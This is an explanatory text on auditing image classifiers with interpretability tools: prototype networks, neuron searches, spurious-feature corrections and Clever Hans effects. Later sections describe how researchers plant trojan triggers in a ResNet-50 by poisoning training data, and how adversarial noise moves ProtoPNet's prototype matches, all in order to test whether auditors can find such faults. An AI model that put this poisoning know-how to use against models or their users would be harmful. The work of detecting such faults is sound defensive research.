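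### Detecting cars in a flood

PCX was at first limited to classifiers, which give one answer per image. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) extended it to two networks that process drone pictures of floods. One marks the flooded area and the other draws boxes around cars. For the car detector, PCX computes a relevance vector for each box instead of each picture, and the remaining steps are the same.

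With four Gaussians, the car prototypes were white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. The blurry cars made up 11% of the training examples, and the network used its features for them in almost the opposite way than it did for the average car, with a cosine similarity of −0.98. Heydari and colleagues suggest warning users when a new detection falls into this group, because it is likely to be less reliable.

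They also conclude that the model developed four strategies for detecting cars, which goes too far because they chose the number four themselves. The layer they analysed is at the very beginning of the network, where neurons tend to respond to simple properties such as colour. This may be why most of the prototypes differ in colour, and a later layer might divide the cars differently.

In one validation picture, the detector mistook a window in a roof for a white car. PCX flagged the detection as an outlier because a neuron for the side windows of white vehicles contributed much more than in the nearest prototype. This difference, Δ, pointed to a plausible cause of the mistake. But this is one example from a pilot study, and it doesn't show how many false detections PCX would catch or how many real cars it would flag.

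Other recent methods also add prototypes to a trained network, but their prototypes are pictures rather than decision strategies. *ProDG* (2026), for instance, uses an image generator to create pictures that show a concept as purely as possible. These could make a prototype's neurons easier to recognise than photographs with distracting backgrounds do, but they would have the same weakness as feature visualizations made with a generator.

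## What do networks built around prototypes explain?

Below, "prototype" means a stored image part, as in ProtoPNet and its successors, rather than a typical decision, as in PCX.

### How ProtoPNet classifies an image

ProtoPNet begins with the convolutional layers of an ordinary image network. These layers turn a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7-by-7 grid, with a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position. Each list describes one patch of the image. A prototype is a list of the same length, so the network can calculate the distance between the two. Chen and colleagues assigned ten prototypes to each of 200 bird species.

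For each prototype p, the network finds the closest patch z and converts the distance into a similarity score:

s = max_z log((‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε))

Here ‖z − p‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists, and ε is a small constant such as 0.0001. A patch identical to the prototype scores log(1/0.0001), or about 9.2, and a very distant one scores almost 0. The score for each class is a weighted sum of all the similarity scores.

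In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 on a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 on a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. With ε at 0.0001, the squared distances behind these scores are about 0.019 and 0.31. Suppose the network had only these two prototypes, each with a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for the other. The class scores would be

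clay-coloured sparrow: 3.954 − 0.5 · 1.447 = 3.23

Brewer's sparrow: 1.447 − 0.5 · 3.954 = −0.53

and the network would choose the clay-coloured sparrow with a probability of about 98%.

Training starts with these weights and has three steps, which can be repeated. The first step adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes. It penalises wrong answers, pulls at least one patch of every training image towards a prototype of the right class, and pushes patches away from the prototypes of other classes.

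After the first step, each prototype is a list of numbers that may not match any image. The second step, projection, replaces it with the list produced by the nearest patch from the training images of its class, so people can look at that patch. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, projection doesn't change a confident correct prediction if the prototypes move only a little.

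The third step adjusts the weights and pushes those between a prototype and classes other than its own towards zero. This makes the network less likely to recognise a Brewer's sparrow because it doesn't look like a clay-coloured one.

### What an auditor can read and change

The network calculates every class score from prototypes and weights that are the same for every input. Together they are a global explanation that is also part of how the network decides. An auditor can look through the ten patches for a class, check their weights, and delete a suspicious prototype. Chen and colleagues automatically remove prototypes whose nearest training patches come from several classes, because these prototypes usually show background.

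With 2,000 prototypes, though, the list is long. Parise and Mac Namee (2025), in *Global Interpretability for ProtoPNet Using Rule-Based Explanations*, regard ProtoPNet's usual explanations as local and summarise the network with if-then rules. One rule predicts a black-billed cuckoo if prototypes 77 and 78 are present and 22 is absent. For ten bird species, they obtained 71 rules with an average of 2.42 conditions. The rules are an approximation made after training and matched the network's predictions on only 70% of held-out images, so they lose the main advantage of a built-in explanation.

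*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such networks, gives three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is a simple linear model, its decisions depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two. Whether people find the prototypes meaningful has to be tested, because ordinary convolutional layers determine what counts as similar to a prototype, and these layers are as hard to interpret as in any other network.

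### Similarity for the network and for people

"This looks like that" explains a decision only if what the network scores as similar also looks similar to the reader. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this in two ways.

They first tried to make the network find a prototype in the wrong place, such as a bird's head on its stomach, by adding noise too faint for people to notice. The noise changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They tried to move each of an image's five best-matching prototypes and counted the attack as successful if at least one moved. It succeeded on 99.5% of 200 correctly classified images for one network and 93.0% for another. Training the networks to resist such noise reduced these rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 20 percentage points.

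This noise was designed to deceive the network, so we can learn little from it about ordinary photographs. The second experiment is more relevant to an audit. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training images of 100 randomly chosen bird species, as could happen if pictures came from different sources. Compression leaves traces that people hardly notice. Three networks trained on these images reached 80 to 82% accuracy when the test images were compressed in the same way, but only 45 to 50% on the original test images.

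The networks had learned to use the compression, which is Clever Hans behaviour. Yet their prototypes looked like parts of birds, and nothing in the explanations showed that the networks relied on compression. Randomly compressing half the images during training largely solved the problem, with accuracy of 75 to 78% on both test sets. But someone has to suspect compression before trying this remedy, and the prototypes give them no reason to.

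### Finding the region that matters

Even when the resemblance is real, the picture of a prototype can mislead. ProtoPNet enlarges its 7-by-7 map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and draws a rectangle around the highest values. But each position in the original map can depend on a much larger part of the photograph than the enlarged map suggests. The rectangle can also include areas that the map doesn't highlight. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) shows a case where the map highlights only background but the rectangle also includes part of the object.

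Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), which Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, introduced, replaces the enlargement with layer-wise relevance propagation. It treats the prototype's similarity score as relevance and assigns all of it to the best-matching patch. It then divides this relevance R among the numbers that describe the patch:

R_c = R · γ_c / Σ_k γ_k, with γ_c = 1/(d_c + ε)

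where d_c is the squared difference between patch and prototype in number c. If a patch had two numbers, with squared differences of 0.1 and 0.3, a relevance of 4 would split into about 3 and 1. The closer match gets more. From there, the usual rules carry the relevance down to the pixels.

Gautam and colleagues applied PRP to a network trained on the horse pictures that carry the photographer's source tag. For one horse prototype, ProtoPNet's own map highlighted a corner that contained both grass and the tag, while PRP showed that the tag's text mattered.

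They also tested whether deleting prototypes can correct a fault. They put a yellow square, like a sticky note, on every stop sign in a training set of traffic signs. The network then recognised all the test signs with a square but only about 6% of those without. Two of the ten stop-sign prototypes seemed to cover part of the square, and deleting both reduced accuracy on signs with a square to 21.6%.

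Retraining the weights of the last layer undid this apparent repair, returning accuracy on these signs to 88.8%. The remaining prototypes had evidently stored information about the square too. On signs without a square, accuracy was 38.2% both before and after retraining, so the network was still poor at recognising ordinary stop signs.

In a second network, trained with the square on only half of the signs, PRP showed that all ten prototypes responded to the square to some degree. Gautam and colleagues therefore suggest using PRP maps to find and remove the affected training images. Deleting a suspicious prototype may not remove the fault, though the prototype is still a useful warning.

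PRP maps can also be hard to interpret. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2023) found that PRP often highlighted nearby edges. For one duck, the prototype showed the back of the head, but PRP highlighted the beak. They conclude that PRP doesn't clearly improve interpretation. This is a fair criticism of PRP's readability, but a confusing map can still be accurate, and the network may have used the beak.

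### Can a 1 look like a 0?

A prototype can also look like one class but count towards another. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) shows this with an older design than ProtoPNet, in which each prototype represents a whole image and a decoder turns it into a picture. The study's network had four prototypes and distinguished handwritten zeros from other digits with 99.83% accuracy. One prototype looked like a clear 0, and the twelve test images closest to it were all zeros. But when the researchers converted the network's weights into votes, 66% of this prototype's vote went to the "others" class.

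The network still classified the twelve zeros correctly, presumably because the other prototypes outweighed this one. ProtoPNet is less prone to this problem because it assigns each prototype to a class, takes its patch from that class and starts training with a positive weight between the prototype and that class. But the example shows that an auditor has to read the weights together with the pictures. This is easy with eight weights and harder with the 400,000 in ProtoPNet's bird classifier, although training pushes most of those towards zero.

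### Studies with users

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested whether explanations help people recognise a classifier's mistakes. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. The comparison below uses bird photographs. In one task, participants saw the explanation for a prediction and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct class, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The results for this second task are for images that the model had classified correctly.

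| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right choice out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree (prototypes in a decision tree) | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| Grad-CAM (heatmap made after training) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet (built-in heatmap) | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

ProtoPNet's users believed a smaller share of wrong predictions than users of the other methods, but they still believed more than half. Grad-CAM did better than ProtoPNet in the four-way task, although it is not part of the model's calculation. Participants' ratings of how similar the matched patches looked did not correlate significantly with ProtoPNet's scores. This agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' objection and extends it to images without added noise.

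Davoodi and colleagues criticise the study for using the misleading rectangles, hiding the similarity scores and asking for fine-grained ratings that people may interpret differently. Some simplification was probably unavoidable, since a full ProtoPNet explanation includes ten prototypes, their source images, heatmaps, scores and weights. The results therefore apply to a simplified explanation, and an expert who saw the full one might do better.

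Sinhamahapatra and colleagues asked 15 people to guess a class from its prototypes, choosing from ten everyday classes such as "toaster" and "snowmobile". They guessed correctly 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree. Yet only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes seemed useful to every participant for identifying the class. The high score is also less impressive than it seems, because some snowmobile prototypes showed the whole vehicle, so participants could recognise it without learning which part the network uses.

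### Fewer prototypes, and prototypes for other data

ProtoPNet's prototypes are often redundant. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe, a water bird, showed its neck. They also trained ProtoPNet on simple classes made of two shapes each, with no shape shared between classes. Both prototypes for a class showed similar things, since recognising one shape was enough to identify the class. A list of prototypes can therefore leave out much of what defines a class without loss of accuracy.

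Several successors change how the network stores or uses prototypes. ProtoTree arranges them as yes-or-no questions in a decision tree. The bird model Kim and colleagues tested had 511 prototypes, and many of them don't belong to the class the tree predicts, which may be why people found it hard to guess the class. ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes and favours features that stand out from the rest of the image. Deformable ProtoPNet allows the parts of a prototype to shift relative to one another.

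Prototype networks can require a different structure for data other than photographs. The red, green and blue channels of a photograph together give each pixel's colour, but each channel of a climate dataset may hold a separate variable, such as temperature or wind. Narayanan and Bergen (2026), in *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks*, therefore learn separate prototypes for each channel. The same convolutional layers process each channel separately, and the last layer combines the similarity scores from all channels.

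Narayanan and Bergen use the method to identify phases of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a weather pattern that travels east through the tropics, and to classify land use in satellite images. For tasks where location matters, the network can also learn how much a match counts at each position. The weights show which variables matter for a class, and the prototypes show the patterns within those variables. They report performance comparable to that of standard networks. No single prototype can represent a pattern that involves two variables at the same place, such as strong wind over warm water, because each prototype covers only one channel.

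### Retraining, accuracy and existing models

The loss of accuracy is usually small. On cropped bird photographs, Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with six ordinary networks trained on the same images. The largest loss was 3.5 percentage points, and two versions of ProtoPNet were more accurate than their counterparts. Adding the scores of several ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but left more prototypes to inspect. People may accept such a loss. Kim and colleagues' participants wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk task, and 10.9 points for a high-risk one. But they had often believed wrong predictions, so their preference doesn't show that the explanations were worth the loss.

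Retraining is the greater obstacle for an outside auditor. PCX leaves the network unchanged, while ProtoPNet has to be trained with its prototypes. Narayanan and Bergen also examine whether prototypes can be added to layers already trained without them. This could save computation, but it produces a new classifier with its own last layer. The prototypes would explain the new classifier's decisions, but the original model could have reached the same answers in another way.

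## What does an audit of an image model's neurons find?

An auditor who cannot retrain an image network can still check whether its neurons respond to the right things. Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens, whose measures of neuron clarity came up earlier, to audit ResNet50v2, a version of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and a network that detects skin cancer. The figures below come from their January 2025 preprint. Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin research institute behind the tool, dates the journal version to August 2025.

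### Making neurons searchable

The software crops each neuron's activating examples with CRP and turns them into vectors, as it does to measure clarity. For a search, the vectors come from an image-text model such as CLIP, and their average (over 30 crops for ImageNet) represents the neuron:

ϑ_k = (1/|E_k|) Σ_(x in E_k) F(x)

where E_k is the set of crops for neuron k and F is the image-text model.

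The same model can turn a phrase such as "watermark" into a vector. To search for a concept, the software finds the neuron with the highest value of

s(p, ϑ_k) − s(p₀, ϑ_k)

where s is the cosine similarity, p is the vector for the phrase and p₀ is the vector for an empty phrase. The subtraction removes the similarity that the neuron would have with any text at all.

A search for "person" in ResNet50v2 found one neuron for hijabs and another for dark skin. The network used the dark-skin neuron to recognise steel drums, which may be a fairness problem. A search for "watermark" found neurons for watermarks and other text laid over pictures. Earlier researchers had mostly come across such neurons by chance.

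No neuron matched the cattle breeds Angus or Hereford, and Dreyer and colleagues suggest adding training data for them. But a failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the network may represent each breed with a combination of neurons, or the image-text model may not recognize them.

An auditor can also compare two networks by matching each neuron in one to the most similar neuron in the other. An older ResNet-50 had a neuron for mop-like textures, which it used both for mops and for the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. ResNet50v2, which was trained for longer, had a neuron specific to the dog. This comparison could show what changed when a developer updated a model.

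### Comparing neurons with two lists

For the audit itself, someone writes down which concepts the network should use for a class and which it should not. Each neuron then gets two alignment scores:

a_k^valid = max_(v in valid list) [s(v, ϑ_k) − s(p₀, ϑ_k)]

a_k^spur = max_(u in spurious list) [s(u, ϑ_k) − s(p₀, ϑ_k)]

Suppose the class is "ox" and a neuron has a similarity of 0.28 with "palm tree", 0.19 with "curved horns" and 0.20 with the empty phrase. If "palm tree" is the best match on the spurious list and "curved horns" is the best on the valid list, subtracting the empty phrase's similarity gives a spurious score of 0.08 and a valid score of −0.01, so the neuron seems to represent palm trees.

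The scores don't show whether the network uses the neuron for oxen. To check this, the software runs CRP on the test images of the class and records the neuron's highest share of the relevance. Because it takes the highest share, a neuron that was decisive in one odd photograph can look as important as one that matters in every photograph.

High-relevance neurons that match neither list deserve the most attention, because only they can reveal a fault that nobody thought to list. A neuron that matches the valid list is what the auditor hoped to find, and one that matches the spurious list confirms an existing suspicion.

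Many unmatched neurons will be harmless, though. Some respond to abstract features, such as a silvery texture. Polysemantic neurons also tend to match poorly, because the average of their crops' vectors lies between their meanings. If half the crops have the vector (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), the average has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with either. In VGG-16, an older network with many polysemantic neurons, a larger share of neurons matched nothing.

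### The ox and the palm tree

Dreyer and colleagues first used more than 50 phrases, including body parts, breeds, landscapes and kinds of farm work, to label the neurons that ResNet50v2 uses for "ox". Some of the neurons matched none of the phrases. When the researchers looked at the image crops for these neurons, they found that the neurons responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. All three often appear with oxen in ImageNet, for example in pictures of farmers ploughing a field.

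The same neurons mattered for other classes too. The network used the neuron for Indian people to recognise rickshaws and butcher shops, and the neuron for watermarks to recognise safes and Lakeland terriers. The preprint gives the number 179 to both the neuron for Indian people and a neuron for long fur in the same layer. Either one of the numbers is wrong or the neuron has more than one meaning.

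The researchers then wrote the two lists. The valid one included "curved horns" and "wide muzzle", and the spurious one included "palm tree", "cart" and "indian person". The audit found that the network relied on all three spurious concepts as well as on horns and fur. The researchers had already discovered the people and the palm trees through the unmatched neurons before they wrote the list, so this was not a blind test. The lists helped to organise what they had found.

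To test how much these features affect the output, the researchers used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures that contained the features but no ox. They compared the network's "ox" scores on these pictures with its scores on real photographs of oxen. When the generated pictures showed only a person, a palm tree or a cart, the AUC was above 0.98, meaning that the real photograph scored higher in more than 98% of pairs. When they showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for over half of the pictures.

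An auditor testing features one at a time could have concluded that the network had almost no flaws. The combined result is still moderate, because real oxen usually scored higher and "ox" can appear among the top five predictions without the network misclassifying the image. Image generators may also have learned to associate such scenes with oxen, so anyone repeating the test should check that the generated images don't contain any.

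A comparison with VGG-16 is more convincing. The audit had found palm-tree neurons for the "ox" class only in ResNet50v2. As expected, when the generated scene had palm trees instead of savanna, ResNet50v2's "ox" score changed much more than VGG-16's.

### Who decides what is spurious?

Dreyer and colleagues repeated the comparison for 26 more ImageNet classes, with a list of valid concepts for each. Every class had at least one relevant neuron that matched none of its valid concepts. The network used snow to recognise shovels, children to recognise screwdrivers and dark-skinned people to recognise steel drums.

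These examples are worrying, but "none of 26" is less surprising than it sounds. Each list has only about 15 phrases, and a class fails if even one relevant neuron falls outside its list. Longer lists would let more neurons pass without any change to the network.

The lists also treat context inconsistently. The valid concepts for "red fox" include "running through snow" and "camouflaged in grass", and those for "pier" include "open water view", but grassland is spurious for "ox". An auditor using the fox list would approve a snow neuron that an auditor using the shovel list would report as a fault.

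Even the cart is debatable, as is the water around a boat. People usually call cattle oxen when they are used for work, so a cart is fair evidence that a photograph shows an ox rather than other cattle. The auditor has to decide whether to accept the cart before writing the lists, and should publish the lists with the result so that others can disagree with them.

### Rulers, plasters and red skin

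In medicine, the valid list can come from professional guidelines. Dermatologists look for melanoma with the ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving). Dreyer and colleagues turned this rule into phrases such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil", and audited a VGG-16 network that distinguishes melanoma from other skin changes. They took their spurious list from faults reported in earlier studies, including hairs, rulers, plasters, pen marks and reddened skin. Their image-text model was a version of CLIP trained on pictures of skin.

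The network had neurons for several of the valid signs, but also for rulers, blue plasters and red skin. It used plasters and red skin as strong evidence against melanoma, and used rulers as evidence for melanoma slightly more than against it. None of the test images with a plaster or red skin showed a melanoma, so the ordinary test set could not show whether a plaster would make the network miss one.

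The researchers tried two corrections. In the first, they removed the 40 neurons, out of 512 in the network's penultimate layer, that they had labelled as spurious. In the second, they used the neurons' activating examples to find and remove training images with the artefacts, pasted artefacts onto the remaining images at random, and retrained the network. Both improved accuracy on clean test images, especially for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

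The researchers added artefacts to clean test images, either by pasting in rulers and plasters cut from other photographs or by giving the whole picture a reddish tint. Pruning made the network only slightly less sensitive to these artefacts, and the tint still lowered the pruned network's accuracy on non-melanoma images by over 20%. Only retraining strongly reduced the sensitivity.

One likely reason is that neurons outside the 40 also carried information about the artefacts. Polysemantic neurons or neurons with a misleading label could have kept some of it, much as ProtoPNet's remaining prototypes still recognised the yellow square after the suspicious ones were removed. Retraining can change every layer, and it shows the network many images in which a plaster is unrelated to the diagnosis.

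Another possible reason is that the tint also covers the lesion and disturbs colours that help the network classify it correctly. Removing a neuron for red skin would not help with that. Each new colour value is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the tint's, so a brown pixel with a red value of 100 gets 0.7 · 100 + 0.3 · 231 = 139. The network had treated red skin as evidence against melanoma, so a red tint should have made it more accurate on non-melanoma images. Its accuracy fell instead, which suggests that the tint had some other effect. Retraining also had an advantage in this test, because it used images with artificial artefacts.

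### Correcting a network with little data

Retraining needs images that show the artefact without the diagnosis, or the diagnosis without the artefact, and a hospital may have very few. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five corrections when such images were scarce. They used nine versions of five datasets, most with 800 training images. In each of these, a misleading feature appeared so consistently with one or both classes that the rarest combination of class and feature had only eight training images and two validation images.

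They measured average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies for each class with and without the feature. A network that relies only on the feature might get 100% on two of the four groups and 0% on the other two, for an average of 50%. One uncorrected network was meant to detect cancer in tissue samples but could use the colour cast of each hospital's images instead. It scored 99% on its validation images, but its average group accuracy on the test images was 55.3%.

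The table shows average group accuracy, in percent, for four of the nine versions. The networks judged whether a face was smiling, whether tissue contained cancer, and whether an ovarian follicle had started to grow. The misleading features were, respectively, the opacity of a watermark, the hospital's colour cast and the size of the follicle.

| Correction | What it does | Faces | Tissue, feature tied to both classes | Tissue, feature tied to one class | Follicles |
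|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 51.3 | 55.3 | 75.4 | 72.5 |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on equally large groups | 57.5 | 63.2 | 81.8 | 82.7 |
| Group DRO | Retrains with more weight on the groups with the largest errors | 56.3 | 72.6 | 81.0 | 79.2 |
| P-ClArC | Removes the feature's direction from the activations | 65.9 | 72.1 | 81.5 | 76.6 |
| RR-ClArC | Retrains with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction | 68.7 | 81.3 | 75.1 | 79.8 |
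| CFKD | Retrains with altered images that a teacher has labelled | 79.6 | 78.7 | 75.4 | 83.9 |

P-ClArC is similar to pruning, except that it removes a direction, which can involve many neurons. It replaces the activations a with

h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − z)

where v is a vector of length 1 that points in the feature's direction and z is the average activation of images without the feature. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), a is (5, 5) and z is (1, 2). Along v, the image has a value of 7 and the average clean image has 2.2. The correction subtracts the difference of 4.8 along v, which gives (2.12, 1.16), and this also has a value of 2.2 along v. The method makes the same change for every class, so it can remove something that another class needs.

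CFKD first alters each image until the network changes its prediction. If the network switches from "not smiling" to "smiling" because the watermark became bolder, the teacher sees that the mouth hasn't changed and keeps the old label. CFKD then adds the altered image to the training data as an example of an unsmiling face with a bold watermark.

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine versions. However, it was taught by a second network instead of a person, and that network was trained on unbiased data, which an auditor would not have. Bender also appears to be one of CFKD's developers. CFKD made no difference on one of the tissue datasets, while P-ClArC improved average group accuracy on every dataset. No method was reliably the best. There were only two validation images for the rarest group, so luck influenced which version of each corrected network the researchers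 kept.

The other four methods require labels showing which images contain the misleading feature. Delzer and Bender ran them once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, which groups images by their relevance patterns. SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine versions, and usually only after the researchers tried many settings and outlined the groups by hand. In one case, it missed the colour cast in tissue images and grouped them by a black bar that covered part of some pictures.

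Wrong labels can make a correction harmful. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC lowered the average for follicles from 72.5% in the uncorrected network to 68.8%. An auditor therefore has to describe the fault accurately before anyone tries to correct it, and then test the corrected network on images where the feature and the class don't occur together.

### Faults in shared models

Many classifiers are built on a large network that someone else trained without task-specific labels. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found Clever Hans behaviour in several such networks, so any classifier built on one of them may inherit the fault.

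These networks turn each image into a vector and have no class score to explain. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore explained why a network treats two images as similar. The similarity of images x and x′ is the sum of the products of their vectors' entries, Σ_k Φ_k(x) · Φ_k(x′). A method called BiLRP applies layer-wise relevance propagation to each entry and multiplies the results:

BiLRP = Σ_k LRP(Φ_k(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φ_k(x′))

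The symbol ⊗ means that every part of one image is paired with every part of the other. Suppose an entry is 2 for one lorry and 3 for another, so it adds 2 · 3 = 6 to their similarity. If a logo accounts for 1.5 of the first value and 2 of the second, the pair of logos accounts for 1.5 · 2 = 3 of the 6.

CLIP represented two photographs of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner, while two other networks, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the truck itself. When the researchers inserted a logo into every test image, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while the accuracy of classifiers built on the other two networks hardly changed. For pictures of people with fish, all three networks responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish, and CLIP focused on faces.

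Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these behaviours to the networks' training tasks. CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, a task that written words and faces make easier. SimCLR and Barlow Twins were trained to match different crops of the same picture, and a person in the centre is often enough for that. More data of the same sort might therefore not remove the problem.

A medical version of CLIP had the same weakness. The researchers built a COVID-19 classifier on it from two collections of chest X-rays, only one of which contained COVID-19 cases. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. But in the collection with COVID-19 cases, it wrongly reported the disease in 40% of the patients who didn't have it. BiLRP showed that the network treated scans of COVID-19 patients as similar because of written annotations on them.

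Pruning worked on CLIP. After the researchers removed the channels in an early layer that responded most to text, the truck classifier reached 85.0% on the images with logos. The melanoma network had lost neurons only near its output, where information about the artefacts may already have spread to many other neurons. That could explain why the outcomes differed, but the studies also used different networks, data and artefacts.

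Networks that detect manufacturing defects can have hidden faults too. One simple detector compared each product photograph with pictures of flawless products, and part of its score came from fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths such detail, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the images before the comparison largely solved the problem.

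### When the embedding model is wrong

CLIP's attention to text and faces matters for SemanticLens because the audit depends on a model of this type. If a neuron responds to the bodies of trucks but many of its crops also include a logo, an embedding model that gives logos too much weight could make the neuron look like a logo neuron. Cropping with CRP reduces this risk but can't remove a logo from the middle of the truck. Kauffmann and colleagues studied the original CLIP, while the ox audit used the newer Mobile-CLIP, so it is uncertain how much of the bias carries over.

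The choice of CLIP model affects the labels. Dreyer and colleagues scored how well labels fitted the neurons and averaged the scores over three datasets and five networks. SemanticLens scored 0.54 with Mobile-CLIP, 0.52 with OpenAI's CLIP and 0.49 with a version trained on the LAION image collection. CLIP-Dissect, which also accounts for how strongly each image activates the neuron, scored between 0.57 and 0.59 with all three. Writing "photograph of a" before each concept also raised SemanticLens's score with Mobile-CLIP from 0.50 to 0.54.

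An auditor is likely to notice when the embedding model makes a good neuron look spurious, because someone will look at its crops. It is more dangerous when the embedding model makes a spurious neuron look valid, because nobody would have a reason to inspect it. For example, if the embedding model has also learned to associate oxen with ploughed fields, it might match crops of such fields with "large muscular body", and the neuron would count as valid. Repeating the audit with a different embedding model could expose some of these cases, though models trained on similar web pictures may share the association. Looking at the crops of the most relevant neurons for each class, including those that match the valid list, is safer.

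## Do these explanations help auditors find faults?

Researchers usually illustrate an explanation method with faults it has helped them find, like the palm trees behind "ox" or the watermark behind "carton". These examples are weak evidence that the method helps auditors, because nobody knows how many other faults it missed. Researchers also rarely check whether someone would have found the same faults just by looking through some pictures.

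Tests with planted faults give stronger evidence. Researchers train a flaw into a model and see whether auditors who haven't been told what it is can find it. Because the researchers know the flaw, they can count how often auditors miss it and compare auditors with and without a tool. If auditors find six of ten faults with the tool and five without it, the tool has added little, even if the six cases look convincing.

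### Twelve trojans in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 that classifies ImageNet pictures. A trojan is a fault that makes the network choose a wrong class when a picture contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The researchers planted the trojans by retraining the network on data in which a small fraction of the pictures had both a trigger and the corresponding wrong label.

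| Trigger (four trojans of each kind) | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| A patch pasted into the picture | A smiley emoji turns any picture into a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| A style applied to the whole picture | The texture of elephant skin turns it into "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| An object that is naturally in the picture | A fork turns it into a "cicada" | 31–43% |

Accuracy on clean pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so the average score gave little warning.

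The researchers tested nine methods that produce pictures of possible triggers. Four were versions of feature visualization. Two of these optimised an image for the output neuron of the wrong class, and the other two for neurons inside the network. The remaining five looked for a patch or pattern that makes the network choose the wrong class when added to other photographs. For each method, 100 people saw ten pictures per trojan and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

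With the best method, people found the fault 49% of the time, about four times the chance level. No method revealed the style trojans. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together and did best overall, though not by a statistically significant margin.

Pictures of neurons inside the network helped less than pictures of the output neuron. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network detects a trigger through a pattern across several neurons, and that pictures of single neurons also show many irrelevant things. This would fit what is known about polysemantic neurons.

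But the way they chose the neurons may also have contributed to the result. They ran validation pictures through the network, doubled the activation of one neuron at a time in the second-to-last layer, and kept the ten neurons that most raised the score of the wrong class. Doubling an activation of zero changes nothing, so this procedure would miss a neuron that responded only to the smiley emoji. The test also used synthetic images, which people find less informative than photographs. It is therefore evidence against this particular way of using inner neurons, but it doesn't show how effective written descriptions would be.

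Heatmaps did poorly even with pictures that contained the trigger. The researchers tested 16 methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation, by measuring how well each heatmap matched the position of a patch. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and records how the output changes, consistently did better than a simple edge detector.

The task was easier than a real audit because the researchers made the pictures for the class they knew to be affected, whereas an auditor would first have to find that class among 1,000. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, which could make them easier to find than ordinary faults.

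### Four secret triggers

The same network had four more trojans whose triggers the researchers kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to identify them. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. All five entries identified the spoon, and two identified all four triggers. One entry also beat the earlier 49% record on the original 12 trojans, but the style trojans remained hard to find.

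One of the two fully successful entries, TextCAVs, doesn't produce pictures. It translates a word into a direction v in the network's activations and calculates how sensitive a class score y is to that direction:

S = v · ∂y/∂a

where a is the vector of activations. It then compares the result with that of an ordinary ImageNet network. Suppose the sensitivity of "lawn mower" to "grass" is 0.80 in the suspect network and 0.78 in the ordinary one, while its sensitivity to "spoon" is 0.50 and 0.05. "Grass" has the higher score, but "spoon" has the larger difference, so it goes to the top of the list.

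Comparing two networks is a sensible way to separate a fault from what any network would learn about lawn mowers, but the comparison network must not have the fault. If both networks had learned from the same ImageNet pictures that watermarks indicate cartons, the difference between them would be small and "watermark" could stay far down the list.

### Neurons behind a wrong comparison

Transluce's Monitor (2024), an interface that applies neuron descriptions to language models, finds neurons active in a conversation with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and groups them by their descriptions. In its best-known example, the model was asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger and answered incorrectly. The groups included neurons described as responding to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses. Both descriptions suggest a plausible cause of the mistake, since 9/11 comes after 9/8 in the calendar and verse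 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. Switching off such neurons led the model to the right answer.

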